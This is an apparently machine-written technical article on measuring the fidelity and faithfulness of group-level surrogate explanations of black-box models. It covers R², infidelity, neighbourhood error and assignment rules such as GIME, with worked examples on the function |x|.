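# Measuring how faithfully group explanations of training data predict a black-box model's outputs

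## What is a dataset-level explanation, and what would make it faithful?

Many machine-learning models are too large or complex for a person to follow. A neural network may combine its inputs through millions of learned numbers, and a person who can see all of them still learns little from them. Researchers who want to explain such a model often treat it as a black box, which means they feed it inputs and record its outputs without using its internal workings. Here f is the model and f(x) is its output on an input x.

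A common way to explain f is to study a surrogate, written g, in its place. A surrogate is a model simple enough to read, such as a short linear formula or an if-then rule, whose outputs come close to those of f. A dataset-level explanation is a set of surrogates that together describe f over a whole dataset. Its outputs can differ from those of f, and even when they match, the surrogates can misrepresent how f arrives at them.

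### Explaining one prediction

The best-known method of this kind is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* It explains one prediction at a time. Suppose that f classifies texts and that x is a message. LIME rewrites the message as a list of ones and zeros, where a 1 marks a word as present. It makes several thousand variants by deleting words at random, runs each variant z through f, and records f(z). Variants that still resemble the original get a large weight π(z), and heavily cut ones get a small weight. LIME then looks for the linear formula g that makes this sum over the variants small:

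Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

LIME keeps the formula readable by capping the number of words in it, often at ten. It picks the words with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then sets the weights of the chosen words by least squares.

The result is a short list of features with signed weights. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for that prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Their classifier for newsgroup messages about Christianity and atheism was right on 94% of held-out messages, but LIME's explanation for one message rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy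 fell to 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects.

LIME's formula is a local explanation, meaning a surrogate that should hold near one input. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines a local explanation as one with low error and low complexity on a ball of some radius r around the input, and a global explanation as one with both properties over the whole region where people intend to use f. The local definition doesn't cover inputs outside the ball. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that features that matter near one input may not matter overall, and vice versa.

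### From one input to a whole dataset

A local explanation covers a single input, so explaining a large dataset this way produces more than anyone will read. In *Learning Groupwise Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2021) used 7,000 film reviews for training and allowed 50 words in each explanation. One explanation per review would come to 350,000 word weights. Ribeiro and colleagues had already set a budget, the number of explanations a person is willing to look at, and chose that many representative inputs to show. Gao and colleagues also fix a budget, K, but each of their K explanations has to explain a whole group of inputs. They set K to 20 for the film reviews, which reduces the total to 1,000 weights.

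The budget K can range from 1, where a single global surrogate covers all N training inputs, to N, where every input keeps its own local explanation. In *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2020) build this whole range at once as a tree, with local explanations as its leaves, one global explanation at its root and group explanations at the levels between. On failure data from 2,500 wells, one intermediate level split pumps of the same type into two groups, which experts recognised as the products of different manufacturers.

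Cars make a smaller example. Gao and colleagues took a model that predicts miles per gallon from a car's attributes and divided the cars into four groups, each with its own linear formula:

- American cars with many cylinders (43% of the cars)
- Japanese cars with small displacement (19%)
- European cars with low acceleration values (19%)
- American cars with few cylinders (19%)

The number of cylinders clearly affects the predicted fuel consumption in the formulas for the large American cars and the Japanese cars, but hardly affects it in the other two. A single formula for all the cars would average out this difference, and the difference would be hard to see among several hundred local formulas.

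*ReasonX* (2026) describes research on group explanations as the study of sub-populations of similar inputs that get the same prediction, sometimes called "cohorts" or "profiles". The car groups are looser, because two cars in one group share a formula that can give them quite different mileages.

Every explanation of this kind has three parts: the groups, a surrogate for each group, and an assignment rule that decides which surrogate to apply to a new input. The assignment rule is easy to overlook because each training input already has a group. But to predict the output for a car that was not in the data, we must first choose one of the four formulas. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues use the formula of the nearest training example, while Gao and colleagues learn each formula together with the region where it applies.

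A score on new inputs therefore depends on the grouping, the formulas and the assignment together. If a Japanese car is assigned the formula for large American ones, the prediction may be far off even if both formulas are excellent on their own groups. The score measures how well the three parts work in combination, so a poor score alone does not show which part is at fault.

### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

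Several things can be measured about a surrogate and the model it approximates, and they are often confused. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted one linear surrogate to the network's outputs. He uses R² throughout, which equals 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the values the predictions should match. An R² of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means they are worse than that.

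| Quantity | What it compares | R² on the insurance data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of f | outputs of f with the true costs | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of g | outputs of g with the true costs | 0.67 |
| Fidelity of g | outputs of g with outputs of f | 0.92 |
| Faithfulness of g | what drives f according to g, with what does drive f | no measurement |

The surrogate matches the network closely but the true costs much less well. It does worse on the true costs than a plain linear regression fitted to them, which reached 0.78. This is not very surprising, since no linear formula can fit the training costs better than least squares does. The drop from 0.87 to 0.67 is more interesting. Eshbaugh takes it to mean that the small part of the network's behaviour that the surrogate missed accounted for much of the network's success at the task.

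Fidelity can also stay the same while the surrogate's accuracy relative to the model changes. On Californian house prices, Eshbaugh's surrogate had a fidelity of about 0.65 both in the middle 80% of the income range and in the top 10%. It predicted the true prices clearly less accurately than the network in the middle range and slightly more accurately at the top. The fidelity score did not reflect this reversal because it is calculated without the true prices. This is appropriate for someone who wants to understand f, since a good surrogate reproduces f's errors.

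Unlike the other entries in the table, faithfulness is not a comparison of two columns of numbers. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the interpretation. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. The experts' recognition of the two pump manufacturers is encouraging, but by this standard it is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

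On a natural reading, the explanation of the four car groups is faithful if each formula's weights show which attributes f responds to within that group, and in which direction, and if the group boundaries fall where f's behaviour changes, not just where the cars differ. Gao and colleagues support their reading of the cylinder weights with a correlation: the number of cylinders is the attribute least correlated with the model's output in only two groups, the European cars and the small American cars. This is a sensible check on outputs, but it shows only that cylinders and predictions do not move together in those groups, which is weaker than showing that f does not use cylinders there.

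Researchers can test faithfulness directly when they already know which features matter to a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any input, then ran LIME as if these models were black boxes. LIME recovered more than 90% of the important features on both of their product-review datasets. This is evidence about faithfulness in the strict sense, but only for models simple enough not to need a surrogate. With a real black box, researchers don't know the important features in advance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, likewise notes that nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, whose results can vary by task or model.

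Fidelity is one such proxy. Jacovi and Goldberg trace its use to an assumption, which they state without defending, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If that holds, a surrogate whose decisions differ from those of f is unfaithful. Applied strictly, this test would fail nearly every surrogate, since nearly every one disagrees with f on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call for measuring faithfulness by degree, which might differ between regions of the input space. This suits group explanations, because one group's formula may be faithful where another's is not. It is a separate and harder question whether close agreement in outputs is ever enough to establish faithfulness.

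### How the literature uses the two words

Many authors do not distinguish fidelity from faithfulness. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected mathematical definitions of the properties that researchers ascribe to explanations, starting from five years of papers at two large machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, and following their citations. They found that papers used the same word for different quantities and different words for the same quantity. What one paper calls robustness, another may call stability or even fidelity. They sort nearly all the definitions under four headings, including "faithfulness / fidelity", which they treat as a single property. They define it as capturing the model's true decision-making process. When the explanation is itself a function g, their formula for this property is the average loss between the outputs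 of g and those of the model f. They acknowledge that this amounts to "simply comparing two functions to each other". The formula therefore measures agreement in outputs, although the verbal definition is about how f works.

Other papers also use "faithful" loosely. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, define fidelity as a "faithfulness degree" and report that studies of surrogates mostly measure it by differences in prediction performance. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) calls explanations completely faithful because every test input that matched an explanation got the positive prediction being explained. Even Ribeiro and colleagues use "faithful" for two different things, a low value of the weighted error above and the recovery of truly important features.

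Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) do draw the distinction in *Unifying VXAI*, but they use the terms nearly the other way round. In their review of 362 publications, fidelity is the broad requirement that an explanation reflect the model's true reasoning. It includes "output faithfulness", which compares the outputs of surrogate and model, and "internal faithfulness", which compares how the two arrive at those outputs, for instance by checking whether the same features matter most in both. They found 34 publications that proposed a version of the output measure and three that proposed the internal one. These figures count original proposals, not how often people use each measure, but they suggest that more effort has gone into developing output measures.

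Recent papers still define fidelity in different ways. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) defines it as approximating the model's predictions, but lists "faithfulness correlation" among the ways to measure it. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which asks when an open language model can stand in for a closed one, uses only the term "fidelity" and divides it into observational, causal and structural agreement. The direction of the scale also varies. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity as a loss, so lower is better, and acknowledges that this is somewhat paradoxical.

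From here on, fidelity means agreement between the explanation's outputs and f's outputs, so higher is better. Fidelity error means any error that a paper reports under the name fidelity. Faithfulness means that the explanation correctly describes what produces f's outputs, whatever term the original paper uses. Generalized fidelity is fidelity on new inputs, where the assignment rule picks the surrogate for each input. It differs from what Yang and colleagues call generalizability, which for a surrogate is its performance on the original task and so belongs in the second row of the table.

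## How is fidelity on new inputs calculated?

Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues, in *Supplement for Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, calculate generalized fidelity, the score on new inputs, as the R² of the explanations' predictions against the model's outputs. Step by step:

1. Hold out some inputs, and make the groups and their surrogates from the rest.
2. Use the assignment rule to choose one surrogate for each held-out input x.
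3. Compute that surrogate's prediction, g(x).
4. Run f on the same input and record f(x).
5. Compare the predictions with the outputs:

R² = 1 − Σ (f(x) − g(x))² / Σ (f(x) − m)²

Both sums run over the held-out inputs, and m is the mean of f's outputs on them. The formula doesn't need the true labels, so anyone who can query f can score an explanation on unlabelled inputs, which are usually much easier to collect than labelled ones.

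### A small example

Let f(x) = |x|, the function that drops the minus sign from negative numbers. The training inputs are −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, and the held-out inputs are −2.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5. The negative training inputs form one group, with the surrogate g(x) = −x, and the positive ones form the other, with g(x) = x. Each held-out input gets the surrogate of the nearest training input.

The comparison is a single global surrogate, the straight line that best fits f's outputs on the training inputs. Those outputs are 3, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 3. They are symmetric around an input of zero, so the line is flat at their mean, 2.

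| New input | f(x) | Prediction, two groups | Squared error | Prediction, global line | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Sum | | | 0 | | 5 |

The mean of f's four outputs is 1.5, and each output differs from it by 1, so the denominator of R² is 4. R² is 1 − 0/4 = 1 for the two groups and 1 − 5/4 = −0.25 for the global line.

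The global line therefore does worse than answering 1.5 for every input, which would score 0. Negative scores have no lower limit. Using g(x) = x for all four inputs would make the two predictions on the left miss by 5 and 1, and R² would be 1 − 26/4 = −5.5.

Negative scores occur in practice. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues tested SP-LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues' method for picking representative local explanations, on five datasets with two models each. In six of the ten cases, R² was negative for at least one number of explanations. They replace negative values with 0 in their main averages and give the true averages in brackets. For a random forest trained on employee-retention data, the average is 0.22 with the replacement and −0.03 without it. The replacement can therefore make an explanation that is no better than a constant look weak but still informative.

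### What can distort R²

Measuring fidelity on the training inputs overstates it. Suppose the |x| example had six explanations, one for each training input, each a constant equal to f's output at that input. Their R² on the training inputs would be 1, although none describes how the output depends on x. On the four new inputs, every prediction would be off by 0.5, and R² would fall to 0.75.

Fidelity scores on the inputs a surrogate was fitted to are not comparable with scores on new inputs. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) compares four ways of building a surrogate for a language model that grades writing. It calculates R² for three of the surrogates on the responses they were fitted to, and for the fourth on a held-out 20%. The paper acknowledges the mismatch, which puts the fourth surrogate at a disadvantage.

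The mean in the denominator can also vary, with some scores using the mean of the held-out outputs and others the training mean. *The out-of-sample R^2* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) defines the score by comparing the predictor under test with a "null model" that always predicts the training mean. In the |x| example, using the training mean of 2 instead of the held-out mean of 1.5 raises the denominator from 4 to 5 and the flat line's score from −0.25 to 0. The held-out mean is the stricter standard because no other constant fits the held-out outputs as well and nobody could know it in advance. In *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure* (2026), a study of investment forecasts, one model leads another by 0.067 with the training mean and 0.047 with the test mean. The choice cannot reverse such a ranking when both models share a denominator, but it makes scores from different papers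 harder to compare.

R² also depends on how much f's outputs vary. For example, the two surrogates −x + 0.5 and x + 0.5 are always 0.5 too high. On the original four inputs, their R² is 0.75. On the inputs −2.1, −1.9, 1.9 and 2.1, their errors are the same size, but R² drops to −24 because f's outputs hardly vary. If the outputs don't vary at all, the denominator is 0. By default, scikit-learn's *r2_score* then returns 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for all others, so an error of one hundred-millionth is enough to lower the score from 1 to 0. Group explanations are prone to this problem because a good grouping may well put inputs with nearly equal outputs together. Adding up the squared errors of all groups before dividing avoids it.

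### Infidelity: predicting a change in the output

R² compares outputs. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, compare changes in output instead. Their measure, explanation infidelity, treats the weights of an explanation as a forecast of how much f's output will change when the input changes. With a weight vector θ and a baseline input x₀, it is

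((x − x₀)ᵀθ − (f(x) − f(x₀)))²

The first term is the change that the weights predict between x₀ and x, and the second is the change in f. Lower values are better. The general form of the measure averages over many random changes to the input. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues instead average over the test inputs and use one fixed baseline, with 0 for every numerical feature and the rarest category for every categorical feature.

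Infidelity is low when a surrogate's slopes are correct, whatever its overall level. If both surrogates in the |x| example were 10 too high, their R² would be −99, but their infidelity with x₀ = 0 would still be 0, because a constant cancels out of any difference. Yeh and colleagues deliberately focus on differences, and a user who wants to know what would happen if a feature changed may prefer this measure. However, it doesn't show whether the explanation predicts the output itself.

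The result depends heavily on the baseline x₀. With x₀ = 0, the two original surrogates have an infidelity of 0 on all four new inputs. With x₀ = −1, the infidelity is still 0 for the two negative inputs but 4 for the two positive ones, so the average rises from 0 to 2 although the explanation is the same. For x = 2.5, for instance, the slope of 1 predicts a change of 3.5, but the actual change is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. This happens because the baseline now belongs to the other group, where the formula g(x) = x was not meant to apply. A baseline can also be an impossible input, such as a car with no weight and no cylinders, which is what all zeros would mean in the original units.

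A single baseline has another weakness. Suppose f(x) = x₁, so that a second feature x₂ has no effect, and compare the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0). The output changes by 1. The weights (1, 0) predict this change, but so do the weights (0, 1), which wrongly attribute it to x₂. Changing one feature at a time would show that the second set of weights is wrong. Yeh and colleagues prove that with one fixed baseline, minimising infidelity only requires the features' contributions to add up to the total change. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) includes infidelity among criteria for faithfulness, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. How well infidelity measures faithfulness depends on which changes the evaluator tries.

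### Error in the neighbourhood of a test input

Gao and colleagues test an explanation around each new input as well as on it. They make ten perturbed neighbours x′ of every test input x, give each a weight ω(x, x′) that shrinks with distance, and calculate

Σₓ Σₓ′ ω(x, x′) · M(f(x′), g(x′))

Here g is the surrogate chosen for x, and the same g is used for all ten neighbours. M is either root mean square error (RMSE) or label agreement, the share of cases in which f and g give the same label. An explanation that fails just beyond the test input therefore scores worse than one that holds over the surrounding region.

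In the |x| example, suppose each new input has two equally weighted neighbours, 1 to the left and 1 to the right. The neighbours of 0.5 are 1.5 and −0.5. The surrogate g(x) = x is correct at 1.5, but at −0.5 it predicts −0.5 where f returns 0.5. By symmetry, there is also an error of 1 at one neighbour of −0.5, while the neighbours of ±2.5 cause no errors. Two of the eight predictions are therefore off by 1, so the RMSE is 0.5, even though the explanation's R² on the test inputs is 1.

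Label agreement on the same eight neighbours can still be perfect. If outputs of at least 1 are labelled "large" and all others "small", −0.5 and 0.5 are both small, so the two errors don't affect label agreement. The two comparisons can therefore rank methods differently. When Gao and colleagues explained a classifier of subjective and objective sentences, the local method MAPLE had a lower RMSE than LIME (0.450 against 0.466) but lower label agreement (0.634 against 0.664).

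Perturbed neighbours may not resemble real inputs. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, added independent random noise to five numerical features of census records, and 72.9% of the results were physically impossible, mostly because of negative capital gains or losses. If a person has neither gains nor losses, the noise makes each value negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three cases out of four. Noise that preserved the correlations between features was no better, at 73.2%. Resampling from similar real records produced no impossible records. An explanation can therefore have a high neighbourhood error because it fails on people who could not exist, and those failures matter little to someone who wants to understand how f behaves on real records.

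### Comparing probabilities

When f is a classifier, its output is a probability for each class, and label agreement discards most of that information. *ExplainReduce* scores classifiers with the squared Hellinger distance. If f gives class c the probability p_c and the surrogate gives it q_c, the distance for one input is

½ Σ (√p_c − √q_c)²

with the sum over the classes. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when f and g have no class in common to which both give a positive probability. *ExplainReduce* uses it as a numerically more stable replacement for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between distributions that becomes infinite if g rules out a class that f considers possible.

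The Hellinger distance uses the square roots of probabilities, which magnifies differences near 0. Suppose f gives a class the probability 0.99 and g gives it 0.90, while on another input f gives 0.55 and g gives 0.46. The gap is 0.09 both times, but the squared Hellinger distance is about 0.024 for the first input and 0.004 for the second. The predicted labels, however, match on the first input and differ on the second. Label agreement is therefore suitable for a user who cares only about the final decision, and the Hellinger distance is better for one who cares whether f is nearly certain or merely confident.

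Plain squared error treats both gaps alike. Burger shows that if events occurred with the probabilities f gives, this error, (g(x) − f(x))², would be the expected extra loss from forecasting with g instead of f under the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). Squared error also works when a linear surrogate returns a number below 0 or above 1, where the Hellinger formula is undefined. In Burger's tests on census data, 18% of the held-out outputs from LIME's standard set-up fell outside the range from 0 to 1.

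### What to compare a score with

An error of 0.16 may be large or small, depending on the scale of f's outputs. The outputs for the car data are miles per gallon, which can be far above 1, while those for the employee retention data are probabilities. On neural networks, the multilevel method of Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues had an average infidelity of 491 for the car data and 0.16 for the retention data, but its generalized fidelity was higher for the car data, at 0.83 compared with 0.40.

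Label agreement also needs a reference point, even though it has no units. If f labels 90% of inputs "approve", a surrogate that always outputs "approve" reaches an agreement of 0.90 without using the input.

Burger's general remedy is to divide the disagreement D between g and f by that of a simple reference predictor r:

skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

A skill of 1 means exact agreement with f, and 0 means no improvement on r. Skill equals R² when D is the mean squared error and r is the mean output. When D is the disagreement rate and r is always "approve", an agreement of 0.90 becomes a skill of 0, and 0.95 becomes 0.5.

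The choice of inputs still matters after this correction. Burger fitted surrogates around 50 points near the decision boundary of a small neural network and compared them with a constant. Their average skill was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.258 close to the points they were meant to explain, where only 4.3% of the test samples lay.

Three reference predictors are worth reporting for group explanations:

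- A constant: the mean output, or the most common label. R² already includes this comparison, while RMSE, label agreement and the Hellinger distance do not.
- A single global linear model, which shows whether the groups add anything. The linear surrogate of the insurance network had an R² of 0.92, but on a network trained to compute x·sin(x), Eshbaugh found an R² of only −0.01. Group explanations with an R² of 0.95 would remove only about 38% of the linear model's squared error in the first case, and about 95% in the second.
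- Randomly chosen explanations, equal in number to those under test. These show whether the method of selecting or grouping them adds anything.

On census data, *ExplainReduce* found that a sparse global linear model had a lower average error on test inputs than even the full sets of local linear explanations, although the model was accurate within the chosen tolerance for only about 60% of the inputs. In the paper's main comparisons, all three of its selection algorithms did better than random selection.

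Random selection would often do well in the |x| example. Suppose the local explanation is −x for three of the six training inputs and x for the other three. Two explanations drawn at random have the same formula 40% of the time, which gives an R² of −5.5. The other 60% of draws contain both formulas and can score perfectly if the assignment is right, so a method that finds the correct pair here does little better than a successful random draw.

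With few held-out inputs, a lead over any of these reference predictors may be due to chance. Gao and colleagues tested on only 59 cars. Hawinkel and colleagues, who observe that most authors report R² as a single number, derive a standard error for it that can be used to test whether a predictor does better than the constant.

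## Which explanation should be applied to a new input?

In the |x| example, the surrogates −x and x reach an R² of 1 on the four new inputs, but only if each input gets the right one. If the input 0.5 gets −x instead of x, the prediction is −0.5, the squared error is 1, and R² falls to 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The same mistake at 2.5 lowers R² much further, to 1 − 25/4 = −5.25, because the two formulas differ by 5 there.

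There are four common kinds of assignment rule. All of them can be tried on this example without changing either surrogate:

| Rule | What it requires besides the new input | R² in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest training input | All training inputs and a measure of distance | 1 |
| Nearest representative (here −1 and 3) | One typical input per group and a measure of distance | 0.75 |
| Explicit region | A stated condition, such as "x is negative" | 1 |
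| Best fit | The output of f on the new input | 1 |

The second rule fails at 0.5, which is closer to −1 than to 3 and so gets the formula for negative numbers. The fourth rule scores perfectly but requires the output that the explanation is supposed to predict.

### Nearest neighbours

Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues use the nearest training input by Euclidean distance. They argue that this is meaningful because their method builds on LIME, which fits its formulas to work near each training input. The argument is good as long as the nearest training input is close to the new one. For SP-LIME, which keeps only some of the local explanations, they use the nearest representative instead. With four representatives for a thousand inputs, many new inputs probably lie far outside the region the chosen formula was meant for. This may account for some of SP-LIME's negative scores, and it means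 that their comparison of the two methods partly compares two rules for assigning explanations to new inputs.

*ExplainReduce* also uses the nearest training input to choose an explanation for a new input, because a set of local explanations has no obvious rule for unseen inputs. In one test, the data formed four clusters, each with its own linear formula, and the method chose the right formula for most test inputs. This case is favourable because the formula changes exactly where the inputs separate.

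The rule also depends on the distance measure, and *ExplainReduce* advises users to choose one that suits their data. If a table of cars gives weights in pounds and nobody rescales the columns, a five-pound difference adds more to the distance than the difference between four and eight cylinders.

The rule is also hard to apply by hand. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) notes that when an explanation is a prototype, meaning a stored example similar to the input, people can't easily check which prototype is nearest unless they have the whole set. The alternative it offers is to apply a prototype to every input within a fixed distance. A reader can check that with a single prototype, but some inputs may then have no explanation and others several.

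### Choosing the explanation that fits best

If f's output on an input is known, one can choose the surrogate with the smallest error on that input. This is valid for inputs already in the dataset, and *ExplainReduce* uses it to divide the training inputs among its explanations. The paper also suggests applying it to new inputs, which may be outliers if their best-fitting explanation differs from the one that suits similar training inputs.

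When best fit is used to score predictions, however, it leaks the answer, because it uses f's output to choose the explanation. Suppose that f's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the explanations are the constants 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The closest constant is never off by more than 0.125, and R² is 1 − 1/16, or about 0.94. With ten evenly spaced constants, it would be 0.99. None of these explanations uses any features, and someone who doesn't already know the output has no way to choose among them.

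The best-fit score is still useful as an upper bound, because no rule that picks one surrogate per input can score higher with the same surrogates. A low best-fit score therefore means that the surrogates themselves are inadequate. A high score is only weak evidence that they can predict f's output on new inputs, unless a rule that picks surrogates without using that output scores nearly as well.

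The gap between accuracy with the correct group and accuracy with a predicted group can be very large. In *Novel Prediction Techniques Based on Clusterwise Linear Regression*, Gitman, Lei and colleagues (2018) predicted the length of hospital stays from about 400,000 insurance claims, using a method that divides data into groups so that a separate linear regression fits each group well. The targets were real stays rather than a model's outputs, but the problem of assigning a new input to a group is the same. They formed the groups on all the claims, including the test quarter, so that every test claim had a known correct group. They then hid those groups and tried to recover them from the features alone, either with a random forest trained to predict the group or by picking the nearest group centre.

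A setting γ controls how strongly the method favours compact groups over groups with a good regression fit. With eight groups, the results were:

| γ | R², correct group | Groups the forest got right | R², forest's choice | R², nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 38% | 0.09 | −0.17 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 86% | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 97% | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 98% | 0.32 | 0.30 |
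| 1000 | 0.34 | 99% | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A single linear regression for all the claims had an R² of 0.30. In the first row, the eight regressions look almost perfect when the correct groups are used, but are much worse than the single regression when either usable rule chooses the groups. Choosing the right group 86% of the time was not enough, presumably because some of the wrong regressions had large errors, as −x does at 2.5. Compact groups are easy to recognise, but the regressions inside them hardly improve on the single one.

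Gitman and colleagues call the scores with correct groups a "very loose upper-bound". They cite an earlier finding that this kind of grouping can produce a very high R² even when the features and targets are unrelated, because it puts similar targets together.

*ExplainReduce* also tests LORE, whose local explanations are if-then rules. When several rules apply to a new input, *ExplainReduce* uses the one with the highest accuracy on the test set, according to its description. This is a milder leak, because the choice depends on other test outputs as well as the output for that input.

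### Averaging all the explanations

Another option is to apply every surrogate and average the predictions, giving more weight to the likelier groups. Gitman and colleagues used the forest's probabilities as weights and raised the R² in the first row from 0.09 to 0.38. *Incremental Seeded EM Algorithm for Clusterwise Linear Regression* (2025) explains that where groups overlap, assigning an input to only one of them amounts to a random choice and leads to large errors, which averaging avoids.

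The same paper acknowledges that the average doesn't match the formula of any one group. This is a serious drawback for an explanation, because a reader who looks at one of the eight formulas can't reproduce the prediction. The 0.38 is a score for the mixture, not for any formula the reader sees. An average can even beat the best-fit bound. If f returns 3 and two surrogates predict 2 and 4, their average is right although both are wrong.

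### Learning the regions and the surrogates together

Gao and colleagues first consider a simpler version of GIME, their groupwise method. It puts every training input in exactly one group and looks for the groups and formulas with the smallest total error. They reject this version because it has no usable rule for choosing a new input's group. One would have to guess from similar inputs or run the fitting again with f's output on the new input, and they recognise that refitting this way would be a data leak.

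GIME therefore replaces membership with a probability pᵢₖ that explanation k applies to training input xᵢ. This probability depends only on the features of xᵢ and on the parameters of the regions. Let Eᵢₖ be the weighted squared error of formula k on perturbed neighbours of xᵢ, the same sum that LIME makes small for a single input. GIME minimises

Σₖ Σᵢ pᵢₖ · Eᵢₖ + λ₁ · (complexity of the formulas) + λ₂ · (complexity of the regions)

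The probabilities for each input add up to 1, so the method can't lower the total error by leaving out difficult inputs. It averages the formulas' errors rather than their predictions, so each formula has to fit by itself. For example, if two equally probable formulas predict 2 and 4 and the output is 3, the average prediction has no error, but the average squared error is 1. For a new input, GIME uses only the most probable explanation.

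The outputs of f influence the regions only through the training inputs. Unlike best fit, GIME can therefore assign a new input without querying f once training is over.

### The shape of a region

Gao and colleagues want regions that a person can understand and that separate the groups accurately. They considered describing each region with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution defined by a mean and a covariance matrix, but rejected it for two reasons. First, a readable region should involve only a few features, but if the covariance matrix covers only some of the features, its determinant is 0 and the Gaussian has no density. Second, a Gaussian without correlations can't describe patterns across features, while one with all correlations needs d² parameters for d features. Their film reviews have 43,548 word features, so each group would need about 1.9 billion parameters.

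They chose the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which describes directions. It scales every input to length 1, so that all inputs lie on the surface of a sphere, and gives each region a central direction φₖ. A shared number τ sets how concentrated the regions are. If cₖ is the cosine of the angle between the input and φₖ, then

pₖ = exp(τ · cₖ) / Σⱼ exp(τ · cⱼ)

For two groups with cosines of 0.8 and 0.5, the first has a probability of 0.57 if τ is 1 and 0.95 if τ is 10. Entries of φₖ can be zero, so a short list of features can describe a region. The sign of an entry shows whether the feature should be positive or negative there. Descriptions such as "American cars with many cylinders" come from these entries.

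The distribution's readability is better supported than its accuracy. Gao and colleagues point to its use in topic models, where it describes words that occur together. But it has one direction per region and one concentration, with no separate parameters for correlations.

It also ignores the length of an input, so the boundary between two regions is always flat and passes through the origin. This suits |x|, whose formula changes at 0. The formula for |x − 1| changes at 1, but the method can't separate 0.5 from 2.5 because both point in the positive direction. Moving the origin to 1 would fix this, so how the data are centred can matter a lot.

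### Fitting GIME

GIME alternates between the two sets of parameters:

1. Form initial groups with K-means, which puts inputs close to a common centre together, and fit one formula to each group.
2. Keep the formulas fixed and adjust the regions by gradient descent. Probability moves towards the formulas that fit, as far as the shape of the regions allows.
3. Keep the regions fixed and refit the formulas, choosing a few features with the Lasso as LIME does.
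4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Gao and colleagues report that this converges more reliably, and to better solutions, than gradient descent on everything at once.

### Does joint learning improve the score?

The two most informative comparisons are with methods that separate the steps. Cluster-then-explain forms groups with K-means and fits a formula to each. Explain-then-cluster makes local explanations first, groups similar ones, and averages the formulas in each group. Gao and colleagues used a support vector regression as f for the numerical data and BERT, a neural language model, for the texts. MAPLE is included here because it was the strongest competitor on two of the datasets:

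| Method | Cars (RMSE) | Wine (RMSE) | Crime (RMSE) | Film reviews (label agreement) | Subjectivity (label agreement) | Newsgroups (label agreement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPLE | 0.175 | 0.371 | 0.282 | 0.718 | 0.634 | 0.777 |
| Explain-then-cluster | 0.368 | 0.346 | 0.515 | 0.739 | 0.759 | 0.770 |
| Cluster-then-explain | 0.157 | 0.283 | 0.288 | 0.630 | 0.655 | 0.686 |
| GIME | 0.127 | 0.236 | 0.240 | 0.774 | 0.768 | 0.808 |

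GIME was best on all six, and on the newsgroup data it stayed ahead when the number of groups changed. Its error on the numerical data was 15 to 19% below that of the best competitor. Its advantage on texts was smaller, with label agreement only 0.009 higher on the subjectivity data. Neither two-step method was reliable, since cluster-then-explain was clearly better on the numerical data and explain-then-cluster on the texts.

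Most of the competitors had no assignment rule, so Gao and colleagues had to supply one. They tried three ways of scoring how well explanation k suits an input:

- the number of features that are non-zero both in the input and in the formula
- the size of those features multiplied by their weights
- closeness to the explained input or, for groups, to the centre of the group

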